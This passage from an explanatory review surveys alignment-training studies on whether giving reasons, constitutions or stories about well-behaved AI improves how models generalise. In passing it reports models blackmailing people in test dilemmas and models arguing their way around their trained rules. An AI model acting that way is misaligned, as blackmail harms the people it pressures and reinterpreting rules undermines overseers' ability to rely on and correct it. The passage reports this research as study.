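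Examples without reasons also generalised less well. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly on dilemmas like the ones in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell nearly to zero. In situations unlike the training cases, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. In the same project, the researchers tried using the company's reward model as an overseer to select good transcripts, but this worked even less well than asking a language model to remove the ones with bad conduct. They think the reward model did not capture well what was appropriate in such situations.

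These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and it is not certain that the reasons themselves made the difference, because transcripts with ethical reasoning may also have been better written or more thoughtful in other ways. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested for the same effect in a much simpler case. They trained a small model on mathematics problems whose final answers appeared in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3 per cent of those answers. When every training answer also included a first-person sentence saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box, it boxed 94.5 per cent.

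The model boxed 94.5 per cent of its answers when the sentence stated the rule, and 62.5 per cent when the sentence said only that the question was one of a larger set of problems. Other irrelevant sentences gave figures between 21.5 and 62.5 per cent. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. The model may have learned to write the sentence before any answer and to follow it with a box, whatever the sentence said. The rule's content still increased boxing, but without the irrelevant sentences for comparison, its contribution would have looked much larger than it was.

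Khursheed and colleagues compared reasons more directly by writing three versions of their constitution with the same five rules. The first gave no reason for the rules, the second said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from America's interests. The models could repeat the justifications they had learned, but all three behaved much alike in tests of harm, honesty and ability, and argued their way around the rules about equally often. According to Khursheed and colleagues, an earlier study by Li and colleagues found that explaining the values behind rules did make a model less likely to reinterpret them.

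The two results may be compatible. The reason Khursheed and colleagues gave for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which would do little to help a model decide whether a shiv is a serious weapon. A reason helps with a new case when it includes the rule's purpose, such as stopping the spread of smoke for a rule about fire doors. The researchers also trained only one model on each version, so they could have missed a modest difference.

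OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a negative result with a different kind of text. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behaved well, including their reasons for rejecting the alternative. They trained a second copy on documents about systems that behaved badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same training in reasoning. The first copy did best on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. In realistic conversations and tasks, the first two showed no consistent difference, and the second did better on some tests.

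Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents than OpenAI did. Training on texts about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment. Their documents described the standard the model was supposed to adopt, whereas OpenAI's were about invented characters in particular situations. OpenAI also left out later safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so it is unclear whether the content of the documents or the later training accounts for the different results.

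A model can also lose what it has learned from principles. De la Fuente and Conmy took a model that others had trained to follow a written philosophy, and found that further training on harmless, unrelated material could erase the behaviour while leaving the model's general abilities intact. A policy supplied with every case cannot be lost in this way, but the judge may still fail to use it, as DynaGuard often did.
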